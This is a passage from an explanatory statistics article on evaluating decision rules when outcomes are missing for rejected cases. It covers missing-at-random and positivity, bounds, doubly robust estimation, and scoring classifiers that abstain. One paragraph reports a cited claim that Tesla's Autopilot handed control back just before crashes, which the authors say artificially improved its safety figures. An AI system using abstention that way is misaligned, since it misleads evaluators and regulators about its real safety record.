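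| Rejected, outcome unknown | 360 | 360 |
| Rejected with steady income, would default | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Rejected with irregular income, would default | 90 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| True default rate | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| True accuracy of the rule | 66.0% | 71.4% |

The lender can see only the first three rows, which are the same for both populations even when broken down by income type. The second population has more defaults, but the rule does better on it because most of the extra defaults are among people with irregular income, for whom the rule predicts default.

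The size of the error follows from a short formula. If m₁(x) is the average score of rejected cases with covariates x, then

E[S] − E[m(X)] = E[(1 − p(X)) × (m₁(X) − m(X))].

Each kind of case contributes to the error its share of the population, multiplied by its rejection rate and by the gap between its rejected and accepted members. For the default rate, with Y in place of S, steady income adds 0.6 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.6 percentage points and irregular income adds 0.4 × 0.75 × 20 = 6 points. Together they account for the 6.6-point difference between 18% and 24.6%. Almost all of the error comes from applicants with irregular income, so the lender should first look for evidence about the people it rejected in that group.

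No statistical test can tell the two columns apart. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) explains that nobody can check a model of the missingness against the data, because the data needed for the check are missing. But Ulichney and Coston add that evaluators can partly test positivity by looking at who was accepted.

Some apparent tests of MAR can't fail. For example, an evaluator might use the formulas above to fill in the missing outcomes and then compare accepted and rejected applicants with the same X. Their outcomes will match because the formulas set them to match. Mohan and Pearl prove that MAR has testable consequences only if at least two variables have missing values.

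For example, a hospital might order a blood test for some patients, a scan for others, and both for some. If MAR holds for the two tests together, then among patients with the same X who had the blood test, blood results should not depend on whether they also had the scan. If abnormal results are more common among those who had the scan, MAR is false, but it could still be false if there is no difference. The lender can't use this check even if it also records late payments, because defaults and late payments are missing for the same applicants.

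Even when MAR fails, an evaluator who knows enough about why data are missing can sometimes find a single answer. Mohan and Pearl give an example in which people's willingness to state their income depends only on their income, and everyone's work experience is on file. Suppose that 80% of high earners who answered are experienced, as are 30% of low earners who answered. The same shares hold for people who didn't answer, because experience affects answering only through income. If half of the whole population is experienced, the share of high earners h must satisfy 0.8h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.5, so h is 40%. This method replaces MAR with another assumption about why data are missing, and it would not suit the lender, whose officers respond to income type directly.

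### What other evidence can refute

If several people make the decisions, comparing the outcomes of the cases each one accepted can reveal that they use unrecorded information. Suppose two officers each see 200 of the 400 applicants with irregular income, assigned at random. The lenient officer accepts 80 and the strict one accepts 20. Under MAR, both sets of borrowers should default at about the same rate. If 28 of the lenient officer's borrowers default (35%) but only 2 of the strict officer's (10%), the strict officer has probably picked out safer applicants using something that isn't in the files.

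*Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data* (Huber and Kueck, 2022) develops a general test of this kind. It checks whether the outcome is unrelated to a suspected instrument, here the officer, among cases with the same decision and the same X. If the test fails, there are unrecorded shared causes, the instrument is invalid, or both. The lender's officers would be an invalid instrument if the strict officer got easier applicants or gave borrowers better advice that helped them repay.

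Huber and Kueck tried the test on American census data about how having more children affects mothers' employment. Their suspected instrument was whether a mother's first two children were the same sex, since parents who want both a boy and a girl are then more likely to have a third child. The test pointed to a violation after they adjusted for a moderate set of facts, such as the mother's age and the father's income. It could not show whether the instrument was invalid, the adjustment was insufficient, or both.

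Passing the test is weaker evidence under selective labels than in Huber and Kueck's setting, where researchers see outcomes after either decision. Take the evasive and frank applicants again, and suppose each officer sees 125 evasive and 75 frank ones. The lenient officer accepts 20 evasive and 60 frank applicants, and the strict officer accepts 5 and 15. A quarter of each officer's borrowers are evasive, so both groups default at 30% and the officers pass the test. But the people they rejected would have defaulted at 50%, so MAR is false. Among rejected applicants, 105 of the lenient officer's 120 are evasive, compared with 120 of the strict officer's 180, but the test can't use this difference because their outcomes are missing. Huber and Kueck rule out exact coincidences by assumption, but here the officers pass just because the lenient one is four times as likely as the strict one to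 accept either type of applicant.

Evaluators can also look at what happened to rejected cases afterwards. Rambachan and colleagues mention using default on other credit products in place of the missing loan outcome, and later health in place of a missing diagnosis. If credit records showed that the lender's rejected applicants with irregular income defaulted on other loans much more often than its accepted ones, MAR would look doubtful. But the comparison is fair only if default on other loans means the same thing in both groups. Rejected applicants may have had to borrow elsewhere at higher interest rates, which could have caused some defaults. Those who found no other lender have no record to compare.

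Later evidence often has a selection problem of its own. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) studies the National Basketball Association's reports on referees' decisions in the last two minutes of games. The reports include a missed foul only if it falls within the scope of the review and the league judges it material. A count of missed fouls from these reports therefore depends on the reviewers' choices as well as the referees' mistakes.

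When the outcome never happens and no good substitute exists, evaluators may have to rely on experts' guesses, as in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. If experts expected much worse recoveries for the patients with missing outcomes than for others with the same X, that would be a reason to doubt MAR. It would not refute MAR, because the experts' experience comes largely from patients whose outcomes were observed.

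## What if some kinds of case are never accepted?

The lender has met the positivity condition so far because its officers accepted a quarter of the applicants with irregular income. Formally, positivity requires a number ε greater than zero such that

p(x) ≥ ε for every x that occurs.

Choe and colleagues write the same condition in terms of rejection, as P(R = 1 | X) ≤ 1 − ε.

Suppose the officers never lend to people with irregular income. Step 2 of the proof above replaces the average score of all cases with covariates x by the average score of the accepted ones, m(x). If no cases of that kind are accepted, m(x) is undefined. The weighting form also fails, because it divides by p(x), which is zero. But a program that applies the weights may not report an error, because none of the accepted cases has p(x) = 0. It would count 54/0.9 = 60 defaults among 1,000 applicants and return a default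 rate of 6%, as though nobody with irregular income would default.

MAR does not help here, because it holds trivially in a group that the officers always reject, where R doesn't vary. If MAR also holds for applicants with steady income, the lender knows that 60 of those 600 would default, but anywhere from 0 to 400 of the other 400 could default. The overall default rate is therefore between 6% and 46%. The rule is right about 540 applicants with steady income and about every applicant with irregular income who would default, so its accuracy is between 54% and 94%. Both ranges are 40 percentage points wide because 40% of applicants have irregular income.

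The law sometimes creates such groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder, or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order, may be ineligible for release before trial. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) adds that some options have never been tried because they raise ethical concerns, have high costs or were overlooked.

### When acceptance is rare

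Suppose instead that the officers accept 1% of the applicants with irregular income, which is four people. Positivity holds with ε = 0.01, but each of the four represents 100 applicants. If one of them defaults, the weighting form gives an estimated overall default rate of 16%. If two default, the estimate is 26%. Even if the true rate in this group is 30%, there is a 24% chance that none of the four defaults, which would make the estimate 6%.

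In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) call a chance of exactly zero a structural violation of overlap and a very small one a practical violation. More data can fix only the practical kind. With a million applicants in the same proportions, the lender would have 4,000 borrowers with irregular income and could estimate their default rate well.

The small acceptance probability enters the variance of the estimate directly. The part of the variance due to chance differences among cases with the same X is

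E[σ²(X) / p(X)] / n,

where n is the number of applicants and σ²(x) is the variance of the outcome among cases with covariates x. If 30% of applicants with irregular income would default, σ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for them. At an acceptance probability of 25%, this group adds a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of 1.8 percentage points to the overall default rate. At 1%, it adds 9.2 points. A common rule of thumb for weighted data divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, the lender's 544 borrowers are worth about 25 equally weighted ones, whereas the 640 in the original example were worth about 441.

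The variance also explains why the condition requires a fixed minimum chance of acceptance, not just a chance above zero. Suppose applicants' credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each applicant's chance of acceptance equals their score, so p(x) = x. The lender accepts half of all applicants, and everyone with a score above zero has some chance. But the average of 1/x over that range is infinite, and so is the variance above, unless outcomes become certain near zero. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) cites earlier proofs that weighted estimates may not follow a normal distribution in such cases, even in large samples. The usual confidence intervals can then be wrong without any sign that they are.

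### Why the two conditions pull against each other

If a computer decides by applying a fixed cutoff to the recorded facts X, then X determines the decision. MAR therefore holds, because nothing outside X affects which cases are accepted. But positivity fails, because every kind of case has an acceptance probability of either 0 or 1.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, faced this problem with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on release before trial. The tool adds up published weights for nine risk factors and flags an arrestee as a violence risk if the relevant total is 4 or more. The researchers had 1,891 cases from an experiment that randomly decided whether the judge saw the tool's output. The output itself was not randomized, so no case had any chance of receiving a different recommendation,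 and the researchers could not observe what would have happened under one. Governments use fixed rules like this partly because the public can check them, but such rules also leave evaluators without overlap.

Human discretion usually creates overlap, because officers who use their judgment will accept some applicants of a kind they mostly reject. But when two applicants with the same X get different decisions, something outside X caused the difference. If that factor is also related to default, MAR fails.

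Recording the missing reason can fix one condition but break the other. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the officers instead reject all 250 evasive applicants with irregular income and accept 100 of the 150 frank ones at random, and 30 of those 100 default. MAR still holds for applicants with steady income.

| | Evasiveness not in the files | Evasiveness in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptance probability | 25% | 0% |
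| Positivity | holds | fails for evasive applicants |
| MAR | fails if evasive applicants are riskier | holds |
| Estimated default rate, all applicants | 18% | between 10.5% and 35.5% |

The lender knows as much in the right-hand column as in the left. The single figure of 18% depended on treating evasive applicants like frank ones. If 60% of the evasive applicants would default, the true rate is 25.5%, which is within the range.

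Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*: adding covariates can improve control of confounding but makes positivity less likely to hold. For example, ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 kinds of applicant, which is more kinds than the lender has applicants.

This problem can be solved if acceptance varies for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If the lender's budget runs out late in some months, officers will reject people whom they would have accepted a week earlier. This creates overlap without violating MAR, provided that late applicants are no riskier and get the same loan terms. Assigning applicants by chance to strict or lenient officers can have the same effect, and a lender can also deliberately accept some applicants at random. A model that withholds answers below a fixed confidence level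 has no overlap unless its operator lets it answer a random sample of the questions it would otherwise leave unanswered.

### Stricter and more lenient policies

Scoring a rule on all applicants requires overlap everywhere, but forecasting the results of a lending policy requires less. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) gives the standard condition that the old policy must have had some chance of taking an action wherever the new policy would take it. A loan that the new policy refuses earns and loses nothing, so the lender doesn't need to know how it would have turned out.

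Suppose again that the officers accept 90% of applicants with steady income and nobody else. Accepting everyone with steady income would produce 60 defaults among 600 loans, if MAR holds for the 60 applicants the officers rejected. A stricter policy might keep the officers and add a check that can only reject applicants. The lender can forecast the results of that policy without assuming MAR or positivity, because it has already seen the outcome of every loan it would make. A more lenient policy of accepting all 1,000 applicants could produce between 60 and 460 defaults. D'Amour encountered the same asymmetry between stricter and more lenient policies in microlending.

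Strict policies are easier to evaluate only in terms of what happens to the people they accept. The lender can forecast a strict policy's defaults and profits, but not how many good borrowers it would turn away, because the officers also turned away some of the applicants it would reject. An evaluator who looks only at results the data can support will therefore see the drawbacks of leniency more clearly than those of strictness.

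### Trimming

The most common response to poor overlap is trimming, which drops the kinds of case that decision-makers rarely or never accepted. The lender would drop applicants with irregular income and report that 10% of the rest would default and that its rule is right about 90% of them. If MAR holds for applicants with steady income, both figures are correct, but they describe only 600 of the 1,000 applicants the lender asked about. Koo and colleagues recall that statisticians have called this "moving the goalposts". *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies from past records, objects that the dropped cases are sometimes the ones that matter most, such as people with an undetected condition. Susmann and colleagues add that when X contains many facts, it can be hard even to describe who is left.

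A milder version keeps everyone but caps the weights. With four borrowers representing 400 applicants, the lender could cap each weight at 20. One more default would then move the estimate by 2 points instead of 10. But if the true default rate is 30% for irregular income and 18% overall, the capped estimate would average 8.4%. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, trimming gave much narrower confidence intervals than the untrimmed method, but the trimmed intervals drifted away from the true value as overlap got worse.

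Susmann and colleagues keep the whole population and calculate a range by assuming the worst and then the best outcomes for the cases without enough overlap. The lender got its range of 6% to 46% this way. The width always equals the share of cases set aside, so the method works well when that share is small. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a kind that officers accept 1% of the time, and one of them gets a loan. The weighting form counts that borrower as 100 people, so a single outcome moves the estimate by 10 points. Setting the group aside gives a range only 2 points wide. In simulations with practical violations, Susmann and colleagues' intervals were shorter than those from standard methods and contained the true value more often.

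### Extrapolating from the accepted cases

If X includes something measured on a scale, the lender can try to project from the applicants it accepts to those it doesn't. Suppose its files show how many of the past 12 months each applicant had income, and officers accept only people with at least nine:

| Months with income | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 240 | 180 | 120 | 60 | 200 | 200 |
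| Default rate | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | unknown | unknown |

The default rate rises by five points for each month without income. If this linear trend continues, the rate reaches 35% for applicants with six months of income and 50% for those with three, and the overall rate is 23%. If the rate levels off at 20%, the overall rate is 14%. Both curves fit the accepted applicants perfectly, so the records provide no basis for choosing between them.

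Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, replace the choice of a curve with a limit on how fast the average outcome can change:

|m(x₁) − m(x₂)| ≤ L × (distance between x₁ and x₂).

Here m(x) is the average for all cases with covariates x, accepted or not. This condition is called Lipschitz continuity, and L is the largest change allowed per unit of distance. Each accepted kind of case then limits the unknown averages near it. If L is five percentage points per month and the rate at nine months is 20%, the rate must be between 5% and 35% at six months and between 0% and 50% at three months. The overall default rate must then be between 7% and 23%, and the rule's accuracy between 55% and 71%. If L is ten points per month, the overall default rate can be as high as 32%.

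Khan and colleagues also mention the assumption that the outcome moves in only one direction. If people with less regular income are never safer borrowers, the default rate is at least 20% at both six and three months. Together with an L of five points, this narrows the range for the overall default rate to between 14% and 23%.

All of this depends on L, and the lender can't learn L from borrowers above the cutoff, because default could start rising faster just below it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, make the same point about any fixed cutoff. When X contains several facts, measuring distance also requires judgment. For example, someone must decide how many months of income are equivalent to a missed payment.

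Ma and colleagues therefore suggest asking how large L would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the lender can afford to accept everyone as long as no more than 25% default. The conclusion that it can afford to do so holds unless the default rate can change by more than about 6.1 points per month. The margin is small, since the rate already changes by five points per month among accepted applicants.

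Smoothness limits can change practical conclusions. Koo and colleagues used them to reanalyze data on pesticide exposure among women in California's Salinas Valley, where exposures to several pesticide classes were so closely correlated that some combinations hardly occurred. Their analysis and one that assumed positivity reached different conclusions about whether a change in exposure for which there were few data affects the risk of high blood pressure.

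The limits can also guide decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule that changes the current policy only where the change is an improvement under every outcome curve the limits allow. In a constructed example, the current policy treated only people at level 10 or above on a scale, although treating everyone was best. Their method extended treatment down to level 4, which improved the average outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for treating everyone. In Dane County, the method supported flagging fewer arrestees as violence risks when the researchers gave a new violent crime little weight. When they gave it more weight, the method kept the existing rule. The new rule is guaranteed to be no worse than the old one only if the assumed limits are correct.

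Researchers who study treatments can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) extends this approach from the effect on people near the cutoff to the average effect on everyone. The extension holds under weaker restrictions than the strong linearity assumptions of earlier work, as long as some meaningful range of cases has overlap. A lender learns less from its cutoff because the applicants just below it have no outcomes to compare.

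### Treating consistent rejection as a label

In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using experts' decisions to fill in the missing outcomes. If experts always reject a certain kind of case, they may know how it would turn out. The method first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. Where the predicted chance of acceptance is below 5%, the method fills in the outcome that a rejection implies. The remaining cases have overlap, so ordinary weighting can correct for selection among them if MAR holds.

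They tried this on reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child was removed from home within two years of the call. The added labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because the model could confidently predict few of the decisions not to investigate. The researchers then altered the data so that workers screened out far more cases without investigation and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated cases now did poorly on the screened-out ones, and the added labels fixed this. This shows that the method can pass on what experts know, but not that real call workers have such knowledge, because the researchers built the workers' accuracy into the altered data.

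Agreement among experts is also hard to establish when only one of them sees each case. To address this, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, check whether the predicted decision would change if one expert's past decisions counted for more. They also argue that hidden information is a minor problem when X predicts the decision almost perfectly, because unrecorded facts can't have affected the decision much. But they acknowledge that no one can test from such records whether the experts are right, and that a bias all the experts share would pass into the labels. A tendency to reject one group more often would pass into the labels only if it came close to always rejecting some kind of case.

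The method suits the hotline better than the lender. Most children whom call workers confidently screen out would probably not be removed from home, so "no removal" is a reasonable guess. A lender, however, may reject everyone with a 30% risk of default because such loans lose money. Its officers would all agree, yet 70% of the people they rejected would have repaid. If the lender recorded all 400 applicants with irregular income as defaulters, the default rate would be 46% and the rule's accuracy 94%, each the top of its range. The accuracy is this high because the rule predicts default for exactly the people the officers reject, and the added labels make all of those predictions correct by assumption.

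### Models that remove their own overlap

A lender that has overlap can lose it by using a model to make its decisions. Suppose the original officers, who accepted a quarter of the applicants with irregular income, are replaced by the automatic rule. Of the next 1,000 applicants, the rule accepts all 600 with steady income and rejects the other 400. Of those accepted, 540 repay, so the rule is right about 90% of accepted applicants, up from 80.6% under the officers. The figure rose because the lender stopped collecting outcomes for the people the rule was mostly wrong about, not because the rule improved.

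Retraining on the new records can make the model worse. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a population in which everyone would repay. A recorded fact x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest. The model multiplies x by a number θ, which is between zero and some maximum. A higher result means a higher predicted chance of repayment, and the model accepts anyone whose result is at least zero. Training on everyone's outcomes would set θ to zero, and the model would accept everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above zero, the model accepts only people with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum, and the predicted chance of repayment for the other 90%, whose outcomes are never observed, falls as far as it can.

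The proposed remedy is to retrain with smoothness limits. For rejected applicants, the method uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's error within the range the limits allow. Applicants accepted by earlier versions of the model also count as evidence, so if the link between X and repayment stays the same, the range can only narrow over time. The lender could use its officers' old records in this way, though they would become less reliable as the economy changed.

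Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lending market over 400 rounds of retraining. By the end, the average range for a rejected applicant's chance of repayment was about 8 percentage points wide, and the model performed almost as well as one trained on everyone's outcomes. A doubly robust estimator was badly wrong, possibly because a fixed cutoff violates its assumptions. In the main experiments, they gave the method the correct value of L, which a real lender would not know. Setting L 50% too high or too low hardly affected the model's performance. In another experiment, they estimated L from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

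## How is a system that declines to answer scored on the cases it withheld?

A score can be missing even when every outcome is known. Suppose a vendor offers the lender a model that predicts default, and the lender tests it on 1,000 past borrowers, already knowing which of them repaid. The model declines to make a prediction for some of these borrowers, so the lender has no prediction to score in those cases.

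| | Steady income | Irregular income | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Predictions given | 540 | 100 | 640 |
| Correct predictions | 486 | 60 | 546 |
| Predictions withheld | 60 | 300 | 360 |

An abstaining classifier is a model that can withhold its predictions. Choe and colleagues define it as a base classifier, which makes a prediction for every case, paired with an abstention rule, which sets the probability of withholding that prediction given X. A random draw with that probability sets R to 1, and the model withholds its prediction; otherwise R is 0 and the model gives it. The acceptance probability p(x) is here the chance that the model answers. If the rule uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, abstention is deterministic.

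Evaluators usually report two figures for systems that can abstain. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, here 64%. The selective score is the average score on those cases, E[S | R = 0], here 546 out of 640, or 85.3%. Choe and colleagues propose a third figure, the counterfactual score E[S], the average score the system would get if it could not abstain. If MAR and positivity hold, the regression form gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.

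A vendor can often raise its selective score by answering fewer questions, which makes it hard to compare two systems that answer different shares of the questions. One solution, from C. K. Chow's work in 1970, is to assign a fixed penalty to each abstention, but someone then has to decide how large it should be relative to the penalty for an error. The counterfactual score doesn't need an abstention penalty, because changing the abstention rule doesn't change the base classifier's predictions.

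### When the withheld predictions matter

The counterfactual score is useful when someone may have to rely on the withheld predictions. Choe and colleagues start with a company that sells image classification in a free version that abstains and a paid version that always answers. A customer who has only tried the free version wants to know how good the paid one is. They also describe a car that hands control back to the driver when its classifier is uncertain about the conditions. If the driver isn't paying attention, the car has to act on the uncertain prediction. A hospital might face the same problem with scans that are difficult for both the software and the radiologist.

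Audits are another use. Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending passes its uncertain cases to judges. An agency checking the tool for bias against a demographic group needs its accuracy on everyone in that group, including the people it declined to assess. Otherwise, the tool could look fair only because it withheld its worst predictions.

The model's score on the withheld cases doesn't matter if nobody will ever use its predictions for them. If the lender's officers will always decide the cases the model leaves to them, the lender needs to know the model's coverage, its selective score and the officers' accuracy on the rest. If the vendor hands over all the base classifier's predictions, the lender can score them directly and doesn't have to estimate anything.

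Some evaluators would count poor withheld predictions in a system's favor, because it was right to withhold them. In 2017, Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević proposed a measure that credits each correct prediction given and each incorrect prediction withheld. Choe and colleagues compare this measure with the counterfactual score using two imaginary classifiers, A and B, and 100 cases. Both correctly answer all 50 cases in one half. In the other half, both answer 10 cases and withhold 40, but A's predictions are right 80% of the time and B's only 60%.

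| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 60 answered | 58 | 56 |
| Correct among the 40 withheld | 32 | 24 |
| Selective score | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Counterfactual score | (58 + 32) / 100 = 0.90 | (56 + 24) / 100 = 0.80 |
| Condessa and co-authors' measure | (58 + 8) / 100 = 0.66 | (56 + 16) / 100 = 0.72 |

A is at least as accurate as B everywhere, but B scores better on the last measure because more of its withheld predictions were wrong. That measure makes sense for judging whether a classifier abstains needlessly, which A arguably does, since four out of five of the predictions it withholds are correct. A customer who will need those predictions should still choose A.

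The two measures always add up to twice the share of cases answered correctly plus the share withheld. For A, the sum is 0.90 + 0.66 = 2 × 0.58 + 0.40 = 1.56. An evaluator can observe both shares, so subtracting an estimate of one measure from the sum gives an estimate of the other.

### Why held-out data guarantee MAR

The lender could defend MAR only by knowing how its loan officers worked. For an abstaining classifier, Choe and colleagues prove that MAR holds whenever the test data are independent of the data used to train the system. The evaluator can then treat the base classifier and the abstention rule as fixed, so the score S depends only on X and the true outcome Y, while R depends only on X and the random draw. Because the draw is unrelated to Y, S and R are independent given X.

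The proof holds even if the model is very good at abstaining on cases it would likely get wrong, because it must identify those cases from X, and the evaluator can adjust for X.

The guarantee fails if the test data are contaminated. Suppose the vendor trained its model on a public dataset that included some of the lender's past borrowers, and the model memorized the outcomes of 20 people with irregular income. It answers correctly for all 20. It also answers for 80 of the other 380 people with irregular income, and is right about 40 of them. The lender sees 60 correct predictions out of 100, as in the table, and estimates the model's accuracy on irregular incomes at 60%. On new borrowers with irregular income, the model would be right only half the time when it answers, and its overall score would be 74%, not 78%.

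Choe and colleagues point out that a model's score on data it has already seen is unlikely to reflect its performance on new cases. They suggest using private test data, such as a hospital's own patient records. Keeping test data unseen is harder with language models, which are trained on much of the public web. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models decline questions they should not answer, lists possible leakage of test questions into training data among its limitations.

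MAR can also fail if the system uses inputs that the evaluator lacks, because the proof conditions on all of the system's inputs. If the vendor's model reads each borrower's application letter, it may withhold predictions about people with confusing letters, who may also be harder to predict. This is the same problem as with officers who notice evasiveness, but it is usually easier to fix, because the lender supplied the letters and can add them to X. The lender can't do that if the vendor looks up extra facts about borrowers and doesn't share them.

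### Fixed thresholds and a guaranteed chance of answering

Positivity is the harder condition to meet, since a fixed confidence threshold violates it. If the vendor's model uses one, it will withhold the same 360 predictions however often the lender asks. Its accuracy on the 1,000 borrowers could then be anywhere from 54.6%, if all the withheld predictions are wrong, to 90.6%, if they are all right.

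To solve this, Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators could require vendors to give evaluators a version of the system that reveals at least a share ε of the predictions it would otherwise withhold, with ε set by agreement. The vendor would not have to disclose its whole model. They argue that the base classifier alone would not be enough, because evaluators also need to know how well it does on the cases the full system rejects.

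They worry that companies can use abstention to limit their liability. They cite a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which they say found 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. In their view, this artificially improved its safety figures.

The proposal would solve the identification problem, but a small ε gives imprecise estimates. If the vendor revealed 5% of the 360 withheld predictions, the lender would see about 18 of them. If the model is right about 65% of the withheld cases, the standard error in its overall score is about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 past borrowers and about 180 revealed predictions, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

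If the vendor chooses which predictions to reveal, it could pick the ones it was most confident about, perhaps using facts the evaluator doesn't have. It would be safer for the evaluator to draw the sample after the vendor has committed to its predictions. The evaluator would then know the probability of seeing each prediction without having to estimate it.

Giving every input some chance of an answer, as positivity requires, could be harmful outside an audit. Patients would sometimes get a diagnosis that the system had flagged as unreliable. Choe and colleagues acknowledge that positivity conflicts with how companies deploy these systems, although they cite research showing that random abstention can improve performance on unfamiliar inputs. For safety-critical uses, it makes more sense to randomize abstentions in a test copy than in the product.

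### The doubly robust estimator

For images or long application files, the lender has to estimate both p(x) and m(x), here the average score when the model answers. The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression form and uses the weighted scores of answered cases to correct it:

estimate = average over all cases of [ m̂(X) + (1 − R) / p̂(X) × (S − m̂(X)) ]

The hats mark estimates. For a withheld case, R = 1 and only the first term, the predicted score, remains. For an answered case, the second term adds the actual score minus the predicted score, weighted by 1/p̂.

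To see how errors affect the result, take all cases with the same X. A share p of them have R = 0, and their scores average m, so the expression in brackets averages m̂ + (p / p̂) × (m − m̂). The correct value is m. Subtracting it and averaging over all kinds of case gives

bias = E[ (p(X) − p̂(X)) × (m(X) − m̂(X)) / p̂(X) ].

The bias is a product of the two estimates' errors, so it is zero if either estimate is exactly right, which is why the method is called "doubly robust".

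Suppose the lender gets both estimates wrong for borrowers with irregular income, putting the model's accuracy at 70% instead of 60% and the chance of an answer at 30% instead of 25%. The regression form then gives an overall score of 82%, which is 4 points too high, and the weighting form gives 74%, which is 4 points too low. The doubly robust estimate for this group is 0.70 + (0.25 / 0.30) × (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.617, which makes the overall score 78.7%, only 0.7 points too high.

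In large samples, the standard confidence interval is valid if the product of the two typical errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. This holds, for example, if each error shrinks even slightly faster than 1/n^(1/4). The condition therefore allows for flexible machine-learning methods, whose errors often shrink more slowly than those of simple formulas with a few parameters. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the bracketed terms, divided by √n. Choe and colleagues show that no method can give a narrower valid interval in large samples without further assumptions. Positivity still matters, because the bound on the bias contains a factor of 1/ε.

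The estimator also needs cross-fitting. A flexible model can partly memorize the scores it is fitted to, so its predictions for those cases look too accurate and the correction term comes out too small. To prevent this, the evaluator splits the data into several parts, fits m̂ and p̂ on all but one of them, and computes the bracketed terms for the part left out. The evaluator repeats this for each part and averages the terms over all cases.

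To compare two systems, the evaluator subtracts one system's bracketed term from the other's for each case and averages the differences. Choe and colleagues also give a version for evaluators who check the results repeatedly as data come in. Its intervals are somewhat wider, but in large samples they remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

### How well the estimator worked

Choe and colleagues first tested the estimator on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. Each of 2,000 cases was a random point in a square, labeled by which side of a diagonal line it fell on. They then flipped 15% of the labels at random. Classifier A used the correct line, and classifier B used a curve. Each abstained 80% of the time near its own boundary, where cases are hardest, and 20% of the time elsewhere.

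A and B had selective scores of 0.86 and 0.81, but their counterfactual scores were 0.86 and 0.74. A's mistakes came from the flipped labels, which are spread evenly, so abstaining did not hide them. Many of B's mistakes fell near its curve, where it usually abstained. Comparing only the selective scores would therefore have hidden more than half of the 0.12 difference in counterfactual scores.

The researchers repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often each method's 95% interval missed the true difference between A and B. A valid interval should miss it about 5% of the time. They estimated m and p in three ways: with linear models, with random forests (averages of many decision trees) and with a "super learner" that combines several methods.

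| Method used to estimate m and p | Regression form | Weighting form | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | missed 100% | missed 76% | missed 100% |
| Random forest | missed 64% | missed 14% | missed 5% |
| Super learner | missed 91% | missed 3% | missed 5% |

With the super learner, the regression form produced very narrow intervals centered on the wrong value. The weighting form worked, but its intervals were twice as wide as the doubly robust ones (0.12 against 0.06). The first row shows the limits of double robustness. Linear models couldn't represent the curved or banded patterns in the scores and abstentions, so both estimates were wrong and the product of their errors didn't shrink. The doubly robust estimator also needed the system to have a reasonable chance of answering every input. When the researchers lowered ε below 0.2, the intervals missed the true value more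 often than they should.

The second test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The researchers hid the predictions that each classifier withheld, estimated the difference in counterfactual scores from the remaining predictions, and checked the estimate against the full set. They scored predictions with the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct answers. Each comparison used 5,000 images.

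| | True difference, A minus B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same base classifier, different fixed thresholds | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same base classifier, different random abstention rules | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Different base classifiers, same kind of random abstention | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals contain the true difference, though the last barely does. The researchers ran each comparison once, so the results illustrate the method more than they test it.

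The first comparison worked even though it violated positivity. A abstained when its confidence was below 0.8 and B when it was below 0.5. Choe and colleagues explain that the two abstained on similar images and had similar scores on them, 0.604 for A and 0.576 for B. With these thresholds, A withholds every image that B withholds, and others. Errors in estimating the scores on images that both withheld would tend to cancel when the evaluator subtracts one classifier's score from the other's. This gives no reason to trust the estimate of either classifier's own score, or to expect errors to cancel when the two base classifiers differ.

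### Asking a language model again

When a language model declines a question, evaluators can ask again and insist on an answer, an option the lender never had with its rejected applicants. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *I-CALM* with PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The model first answered or said "I don't know", and then had to give its best guess on every question it had declined.

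They tried several instructions with the same model, GPT-5 mini. One just asked for an answer. Another asked it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Their own prompt, I-CALM, asks the model to state its confidence, announces a reward for admitting ignorance and a penalty for errors, and adds five principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The published figures for coverage and errors imply the following accuracies:

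| Instruction | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy on withheld questions | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 97% | 47% | 9% | 46% |
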